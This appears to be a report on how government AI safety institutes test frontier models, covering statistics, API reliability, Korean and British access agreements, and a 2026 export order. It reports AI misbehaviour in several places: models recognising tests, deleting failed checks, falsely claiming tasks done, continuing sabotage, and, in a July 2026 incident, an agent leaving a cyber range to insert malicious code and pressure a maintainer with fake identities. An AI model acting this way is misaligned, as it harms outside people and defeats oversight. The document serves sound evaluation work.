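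But the split makes the final score less precise. A test of 200 questions might leave 50 for the evaluation set, and a score of 70% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points. Members describe their percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions does not need to use three-quarters of them for tuning.

During elicitation, the evaluator rewrites instructions the model misunderstood, changes the format of the answers and adjusts settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The Network wants evaluators to record every change, including the ones they discarded, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. Evaluators should mark every model's answers the same way, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's score.

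The number of attempts also affects what a score means. Some tests count a question as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The 89% figure is relevant to a hacker who can run each attempt and see whether it works, while the 20% figure is relevant to somebody who will act on the first answer.

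Britain's AI Security Institute lists five ways to bring out a model's abilities: better prompts, better settings, fine-tuning, breaking the safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it try repeatedly. An ordinary API customer can write prompts and scaffolding and change some settings. Fine-tuning is possible only if the developer offers it, and attempts to break safeguards may violate the terms of use. The institute used all five and still thought it was far from being able to claim it had found the most a determined user could get out of a model.

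When the tuning is finished, the Network advises doing a few small runs to find faults before the full run. Evaluators should keep complete transcripts from both the model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They should then read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, because the model may have put the right answer in the wrong format or politely avoided the question. High scores need checking too, because models sometimes look up the answers online or delete the checks that their code failed. If there are too many transcripts to read, another model can scan them, as long as people check a sample of its verdicts.

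### How much a sample can show

The Network tells evaluators to report their uncertainty, for example as a confidence interval, but its guide contains no worked example. Suppose an institute draws 300 prompts at random from a large bank of harmful requests, sends each one to a model, and gets no harmful replies. If the model's true rate of harmful replies to that bank is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The institute can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one harmful reply more than 95% of the time.

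The limit covers only prompts from the same source, so a test with plain requests in English doesn't measure how the model handles requests in Telugu or jailbreaks. The prompts must also be independent. If the institute has only 30 distinct requests, each reworded ten times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, it has only 30 observations and the limit rises to about 10%. A judge that misses unacceptable replies also raises the limit. In Japan's part of the February 2025 exercise, the judge model caught only about half of one model's unacceptable replies. If a judge that misses half flags nothing in 300 replies, the institute can claim only that the rate of unacceptable replies is below about 2%.

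A rate of 1% may still be too high, because a million such requests would produce 10,000 harmful replies. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, an institute would need to send about 30,000 prompts and get no harmful replies.

Now suppose the institute sends 500 prompts in each of two languages, and gets 20 harmful replies in the first (4%) and 45 in the second (9%). The margin of error for the difference is

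1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 500) ≈ 0.03

The rates therefore differ by 5 points, give or take about 3. Because the range from 2 to 8 points does not include zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With only 100 prompts per language, the same difference would have a margin of about 7 points, and the institute could not rule out that the model was equally safe in both languages.

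This formula treats the two sets of prompts as separate samples. If one set is a translation of the other, the institute can compare the replies prompt by prompt, which usually gives a narrower margin. If every prompt that produced a harmful reply in the first language also did so in the second, the margin would be about 2 points. But an institute that tests many languages will find some differences by chance. Ten languages make 45 pairs, so even if a model were equally safe in all of them, about two comparisons would appear significant at the usual 5% level. The margins also don't account for a bad translation or a judge that is stricter in one language, and the joint exercises had both problems.

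### What an API customer cannot control

Scores are harder to interpret when a model is tested through an API, because the customer cannot be sure that every answer came from the same model or that a wrong answer means the model lacked the ability.

Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a test's questions about dangerous chemistry, but it refuses a quarter of the questions or a filter blocks its replies to them. If the refusals are spread evenly, the model will score 60%. The Network tells evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on, but API customers usually cannot turn them off. Evaluators can at least count refusals separately from wrong answers. They may still miss deliberately vague answers, and members say there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals.

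Developers also limit how fast customers can send requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that these limits, together with tight budgets, usually stop auditors from repeating a test often enough to detect small differences. The rules can also change without warning. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, were monitoring models by requesting one token of output (a word or part of a word). In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models for requests sent through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

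The model itself may change too. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

Some changes to a model's behaviour are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An institute that tested the model during those weeks could have underestimated it.

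Different companies may also serve the same open-weight model differently. Some quantise it, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. This saves memory but can make the model less accurate. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for one of OpenAI's open models. Scores on a mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and low-precision versions did worst. That is a gap of 9.5 points, but the paper also gives it as 12.5, so its size is uncertain. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) found that the software used to run a model could significantly change its scores, even with random sampling turned off. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts of the same model may also set different limits on text length.

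The French government has run into these problems on its public site for comparing chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site's team cannot verify whether a closed model's reply came from the model alone or the company also used other tools, extra processing or a system that routes requests between models.

Unofficial resellers are the least reliable source of API access. Some researchers use them because the developer does not sell to their country or charges too much. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high. An institute that has lost official access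 therefore cannot rely on a reseller instead.

The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch a badly served model. But it recommends using the exploratory set for this, and that set's five questions can reveal only large faults. A model whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70% would still get all five right about one time in six.

### Checking which model answered

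A better check is to compare many answers from two APIs statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The evaluator collects about ten completions of each of 25 prompts from the API, and as many from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference. A program then takes pairs of completions of the same prompt and counts the positions where their text matches. From these counts it calculates

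average match within the reference + average match within the API − 2 × average match between the two

If both services run the same model, a completion from the API should resemble a reference completion about as closely as two reference completions resemble each other, so the result should be close to zero. To find out how large a result chance could produce, the evaluator can shuffle all the completions into two random groups many times, repeating the calculation after each shuffle. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the evaluator concludes that the two services differ.

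With ten completions per prompt, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but it detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found 11 that differed from the weights Meta had published.

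A dishonest provider can defeat such tests. Cai and colleagues simulated one that used a quantised model for only 20% of its replies. The test caught it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider. They also trained classifiers to recognise quantised models by their writing, but these did no better than guessing. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also answer them with the genuine model and give everyone else a cheaper one.

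More recent tests are cheaper and often more sensitive. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and compared the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year. But it requires grey-box access to those probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned.

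The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues removes that requirement by using prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that it switches between them even at the lowest setting for randomness. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The method did not work on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

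*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that relies on models being bad at choosing at random. A model repeatedly asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour will favour some answers, and different models favour different ones. The evaluator asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 attempts and a reseller's model picks it in 20 of 50. If the two models were the same, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 comparisons. The test combines the results of all five questions into one probability.

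For the four models the team studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. However, a different system prompt or setting can cause a false alarm. When the team made large changes to the instructions for GPT-6 Sol, the test flagged it every time, even though the model was the same. The test also cannot identify the cause of a difference.

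All of these methods need a trustworthy reference, and for a closed model an institute has only the developer's own API. It can check whether a reseller's service matches the developer's, or whether the developer's service has changed since last month, but not whether the API serves the model described in the developer's safety report. A match also does not show that the model is safe. The tests are most useful as an inexpensive way to detect changes, which an institute can run before and after an evaluation and every week from then on. If they detect a change, the institute should repeat its safety tests, although the change may turn out to be harmless.

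### When a model recognises a test

Even if an institute has tested the right model, the model may have recognised that it was being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A multiple-choice question about nerve agents, for example, looks more like an exam than a request from a terrorist.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of an institute's prompts as tests and never gives a harmful reply to them. When it does not recognise a prompt as a test, it gives a harmful reply 5% of the time. Its overall rate in the evaluation is 0.5%, so the institute has about a 22% chance of seeing no harmful replies in 300 prompts. If it saw none, it would report a rate below 1%, while real users who made the same requests would get harmful replies 5% of the time. Sending more prompts would only measure the 0.5% more precisely. The 1% limit applies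 only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and the model can distinguish the institute's prompts from its users' prompts.

The Network treats a model's awareness of being tested as a threat to external validity, the extent to which test results carry over to real conditions. If a model writes that it thinks it is in a test, evaluators should report this with the results and discuss how it may have affected them. But members say that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring unvoiced awareness is still an open research question. An API customer has few ways to look for it, because some APIs hide the model's written reasoning and black-box access does not include the activations, where researchers might otherwise find signs of it.

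An institute can try to make its tests look more like ordinary use. The AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between AI systems and the kind of user that worries the evaluator, such as an inexperienced attacker. An institute could also send the same requests in two forms, one like an exam and one like an ordinary message. Different behaviour would show that the form mattered, but if the model behaved the same both times, it might have recognised both as tests.

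Test awareness is less of a problem for claims that a model can do something, because a working cyberattack is evidence of ability whether or not the model recognised the test. However, the model may have treated the request as a harmless exercise and might refuse a real attacker who asked for the same thing.

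## South Korea: agreements with developers and the June 2026 export order

An institute that tests a model through an API depends on the developer to keep the service running. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Within a week South Korea had signed safety agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. South Korea's AI Safety Institute was therefore preparing to evaluate Anthropic's models while it had no access to the two most capable ones.

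### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both ran on the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that want to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model and would face penalties for not complying. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled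 both models worldwide. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have broken the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had earlier declined to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the claim to researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

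Officials also worried about who had early access to Mythos. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access, then disclosed about 50 more and took days to identify them. Officials eventually found a South Korean telecommunications company on the list that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access, but the episode reportedly damaged the administration's confidence in Anthropic's ability to protect sensitive technology.

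Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and by that evening the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later found that at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Amazon had shown that a bypass was possible, and Anthropic did not deny this. The dispute was over how much the bypass mattered, which depended on what an attacker could already do with other models. An institute that reports a dangerous output should therefore try the same request on weaker models before drawing conclusions about the new one.

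*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes two outside commentators with different views of the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon.

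### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

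It is also unclear whether using a model through an API counts as an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the model's replies, not its weights or code. The government could answer that a rival might train its own model on enough of those replies. The essay finds this argument weak because the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can recover something like the source code from it.

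The Commerce Department's past advice supports the critics. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department said remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

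If Commerce's reading is right, the department can stop foreigners from using any American model by sending a private letter to the company that develops it. An institute abroad would get no notice and have no part in the decision.

### How access came back

G7 leaders were meeting in Evian, France, that week. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, describes talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over dinner on 15 June. Diplomats discussed letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models but had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. Two days later, French President Emmanuel Macron discussed the idea with other leaders and the heads of AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

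The first exemption did little for the allies. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. All of the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members.

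In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also made new commitments to the US government, including computing power for government tests and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and its staff will work alongside government testers. Anthropic made no such offer to foreign governments, though it hoped the arrangement might become the start of a template for international coordination.

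### What the order meant for a foreign evaluator

Fable 5 went on public sale on 9 June. A foreign institute that started work that day had four working days before it lost access for 19 days. Four working days is a fifth of the minimum evaluation time in the European code of practice. During the outage, the institute could still read its saved transcripts, but it could not repeat an odd result or finish a run.

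By then, Fable 5 had a new filter that safeguard tests from before 12 June did not cover, so the institute would have had to run those tests again. When a filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A tester whose software ignored the notice could grade Opus 4.8's answers and report the results as Fable 5's.

The loss could also affect tests of other companies' models. An institute that used Fable 5 as its judge model would have needed a replacement, which might be more lenient or stricter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for every tool that called the models, directly or indirectly. Institutes have the same reason to keep a list of such tools, and to check a second judge model against human raters before they need it.

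Governments with special access lost it too. Reuters reported on 3 June that South Korea's internet security agency had joined Glasswing at the start of the month, but the agency could no longer use Mythos after the order. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reports that the science ministry was still "verifying the facts" two days after the order. According to Chatham House, the European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies leaves everyone with less shared evidence and does not make the United States any readier for an AI-related crisis.

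OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. On 26 June, nine days after signing its agreement with the Korean institute, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the US government's request. A foreign institute outside that group could not buy access because the models were not yet on public sale.

### What South Korea signed

The Korean institute opened in November 2024 within a state research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. It advises the government and companies but cannot approve or block a model's release. Its dealings with foreign developers are based on three memoranda of understanding, two of which the science ministry signed.

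The ministry signed the first of the three agreements, with Google DeepMind, in April 2026. The fullest account of the three is a ZDNet Korea article, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026), which describes the DeepMind agreement as a basis for further talks on safety frameworks and testing methods.

The institute itself signed the memorandum with OpenAI on 17 June. The two sides will share methods and benchmarks for testing models in high-risk areas. They also plan joint tests for safety problems and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), using Korean-language data that the institute built. These tests could reveal failures that an American team would miss. But OpenAI could train on any questions it receives, so the institute has reason to withhold some.

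The agreement might also produce outside-the-box information. Under South Korea's AI law, certain duties apply when the computation used in training reaches a threshold, but the government cannot measure that computation from outside. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026), a report in the newspaper ETNews, describes cooperation on this as something hoped for, not something OpenAI promised.

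The science ministry announced the memorandum with Anthropic on 18 June, while the export order was still in force. According to Digital Today, the memorandum covers the effects of AI on cyberattacks and defence, the safety and misuse of models in Korean, and red-team tests of autonomous agents. In a post about its new Seoul office, Anthropic (2026) says it will evaluate model safety in Korean with the institute and exchange information on cyber threats with the government.

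None of these accounts mentions testing before release, word probabilities, activations or weights. An unpublished clause could still cover these, but the director's comments suggest that the institute still lacked early access five months later. In a November interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), he listed access to models before release as a task still to be done. He said that companies do not let the institute in just because it wants to evaluate a model, and that it would need diplomacy, new rules and better testing skills to gain access.

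The ministry has had more success getting models for cyber defence. In May South Korea joined an OpenAI programme for governments, and the ministry's Ryu Jaemyung said it had "secured access to OpenAI's latest models", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. The internet security agency's place in Glasswing served a similar purpose. But using a model to look for security flaws in the country's networks is not the same as evaluating it. The agency may learn a good deal about what the model can do without learning how easily an attacker could get past the public version's safeguards.

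### Agreements elsewhere

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June, the day of the export order. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that they will develop testing methods together, including tests across languages, and "explore ways to access" frontier models. This goes slightly further than the Korean agreements because it at least puts access up for discussion. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft, which builds its own models, is not a leading developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Microsoft does sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, which might help Singapore run its tests, but the company that built an unreleased model would presumably decide who could see it.

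| Agreement | Government signatory | Testing work promised | Model access, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Science ministry | Talks on safety frameworks and testing methods | None |
| Singapore and Microsoft, 12 June 2026 | Media and technology regulator | Joint testing methods, including across languages | To be explored |
| South Korea and OpenAI, 17 June 2026 | AI Safety Institute | Shared methods and benchmarks, joint tests in Korean | None |
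| South Korea and Anthropic, announced 18 June 2026 | Science ministry | Safety tests in Korean, red-teaming of agents | None |

Japan's institute had an agreement with OpenAI before South Korea's did. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) lists the United States, Britain and Japan as the first three countries to have one. This order reveals little about how much access each institute has. The American and British governments tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, while the Korean institute, which now also has an agreement to work with Anthropic, was still seeking early access in November.

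Canada joined OpenAI's programme for governments before South Korea, and Japan joined at the same time. As in South Korea, membership lets a government use advanced models for security work but does not give it a right to evaluate them. Canada and Australia may receive some findings from Britain under their agreements with its government. An institute that relies on a British report has to trust the British tests, but it does not need its own agreement with the developer.

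### Publishing the results

Until June 2026, outsiders could learn very little from the Korean institute's work. In May it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested since January 2025, but the list included no scores and little more than the models' names and the kinds of test. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. According to 이's article, people in the industry suspected the institute was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones.

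On 15 June the institute published what was effectively its first detailed report. It had worked with Singapore's institute to test whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Some agents that did their tasks well were still careless with data. Others claimed to have finished a task when they had never used the tools it required. These findings could help a government office decide what to check before giving an agent access to its files, but not which product to avoid, because the report calls the models A, B and C.

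The director then said that the institute would publish as much as possible of its future evaluations unless the company objected, and that it might hide some models' names at a company's request. This is better than publishing no scores, but it gives companies a veto. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to object, the published results will make models look safer than they are. The institute could reduce this problem by stating how many evaluations it completed and how many companies refused publication, so that readers would know how much was missing.

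In his November interview, the director listed evaluations for the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, for Kakao and for the National Assembly, as well as the joint study with Singapore, but cited no new detailed results. The institute plans to open a website, perhaps early in 2027, where the public can report harm from AI. In November it recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and risks, which it will check and pass on to the companies. These reports may reveal problems in real use that a planned test would miss, and the institute can collect them without a developer's permission.

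### What a memorandum is worth

The main argument for a memorandum is that it can start a working relationship quickly, without a new law. Staff on both sides get to know one another, and a company may be more willing to discuss a jailbreak with people it trusts. A small institute can also learn how a developer runs its own tests, which helps the institute avoid mistakes even when it tests through a public API. IMDA argues that such partnerships are necessary because AI is developing too fast for anyone to manage alone.

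A memorandum can also provide a channel for communication in a crisis. In May South Korean officials asked Anthropic for notice of vulnerabilities in major systems before it made them public, according to Digital Today. Early warning could give Korean banks time to repair their software, and it does not require access to the model that found the flaw. The June agreement included a promise to share information on cyber threats.

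But through such a channel, the company can share only what it knows and is allowed to disclose. Anthropic says it received the order on the afternoon of the 12th and had to act at once, so even a close partner could have had a few hours' warning at most.

Memoranda of understanding do not usually create legally enforceable duties, and either side can normally withdraw. The Korean ones are also vague. IANS reported that the institute and OpenAI would settle the details at a later working-level meeting. The public accounts do not specify how many models the institute will test, for how long, or whether it can publish its findings. Anthropic's promises to the US government are also voluntary, but they are more specific. If American testers do not receive a major new model before its release, officials can tell that Anthropic has broken its promise. The Korean institute could spend a year exchanging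 benchmarks without seeing an unreleased model, and neither company would have broken any publicly known promise.

A more precise agreement would solve part of this problem. For example, it could guarantee 20 working days with each major model before release, provide a version without refusal training, and require the company to extend the testing period after an interruption. But even a binding contract could not oblige an American company to break an American export order. To protect its access from such an order, South Korea would need an assurance from Washington.

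Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Nam that South Korea should use its strength in making computer chips, which every advanced model needs, as leverage to secure a place among the trusted partners. He thought replacing the leading foreign models with Korean ones would be extremely difficult. The government's programme to build Korean models could still give the institute some to test from developers within reach of Korean law.

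## Britain: testing before release, and the September 2026 interruption

The leading AI developers voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test many of their models before public release, which is access the Korean institute was still seeking in November 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI's experience is therefore a fair guide to how much access a foreign evaluator can get by asking.

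### What developers have let the institute do

By August 2026 the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had evaluated more than 30 models, according to CEPA. It found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before releasing the model in 2025. When Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, the institute was the only body outside the United States that could judge the model for itself, and it published an evaluation within a week.

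The institute has often worked with its American counterpart. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability well below that of the most recent frontier models.

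The institute's reports partly describe what this access includes. As a trusted partner, it can switch off cyber classifiers, the filters that developers place around a model to block hacking requests, though the model's own refusal training stays in place. It has also read models' full written reasoning. Institute staff had both kinds of access for all the models they analysed in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). But most of their runs of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 returned only a summary of the reasoning, so they ran each model another 100 times to collect the full text.

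There is little evidence of deeper access. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the models' actions, writing and answers, and had no information about how the developers had trained the models. They suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks at the expense of sound reasoning, but could not test this properly. It is unclear whether the institute has ever used white-box methods on a closed model.

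The institute has also had little time to test some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2026 it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for four business days, from Tuesday the 10th to Friday the 13th. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days.

AISI's conclusions reflect these limits. In one set of tests, it checked whether models would carry on with sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so most often (7% of the time), followed by Sonnet 4.6 (4%) and Opus 4.6 (3%), while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned readers to interpret the results cautiously, because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and models were getting better at recognising evaluations.

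### The July 2026 incident

Testing a model with its filters off can endanger people outside the test. In late July 2026 the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' filters off and with internet access so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

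In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The actions began on 25 July. The institute noticed on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself, which might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

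The institute used Mythos 5 in 43 runs, including nine of the ten affected runs. About a fifth of the model's runs were affected, but this is a poor estimate of how often it behaves this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. The task was also unusually hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The institute does not think the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions.

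The British institute had opened the internet connection on purpose, so the models did not break out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the incident with three others, in which a misconfigured test by another evaluator had accidentally let Claude models reach the internet. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI stressed that the configuration did not reflect ordinary use of its model.

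The institute has since changed how it runs such tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time they grant it, rather than granting it by default, and the institute is building finer network controls into its ranges. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it missed at the time.

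The incident shows that an evaluator abroad who tests a model with reduced safeguards may also have to contain it. Even when the model runs on a developer's servers, the evaluator usually supplies the machine on which the agent types its commands, along with that machine's internet connection. Once the developer's filters are off, the evaluator's own controls may be the only technical barrier left, and the evaluator must set them without knowing how the developer trained the model. A small institute that cannot afford live monitoring could store the necessary tools on a local server and block internet access, though this would make the test less realistic. Developers may reasonably want to see such arrangements before they turn off any safeguards.

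The follow-up study suggests that evaluators cannot make up for weak controls by asking a model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the most serious run with simulated tools and no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 pieces. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

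The institute depended on Anthropic's help for this work. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. Anthropic published its own analysis, and the institute gave the transcripts to METR for an independent review. An evaluator with only customer access could have recorded what the agent did but would have struggled to investigate why.

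### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA in August that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust". Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, though similar American organisations had received it. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

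On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day, Stan writes, and the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model.

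An unnamed senior official told Politico that Washington's reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared a new model with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives whoever has it first a chance to repair or exploit them. The official added that the models came from American companies and that Washington had followed this policy for every new frontier model.

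That last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access, unless American testers had always gone first without objection. In June both governments had tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch. The security argument is also weaker for a close ally than for a rival, since British banks and hospitals run much of the same software and need the same repairs. But Washington was asking for priority rather than a permanent ban, so the institute might still have received each model later. With a launch date approaching, it could then have lost much of the few days it usually gets.

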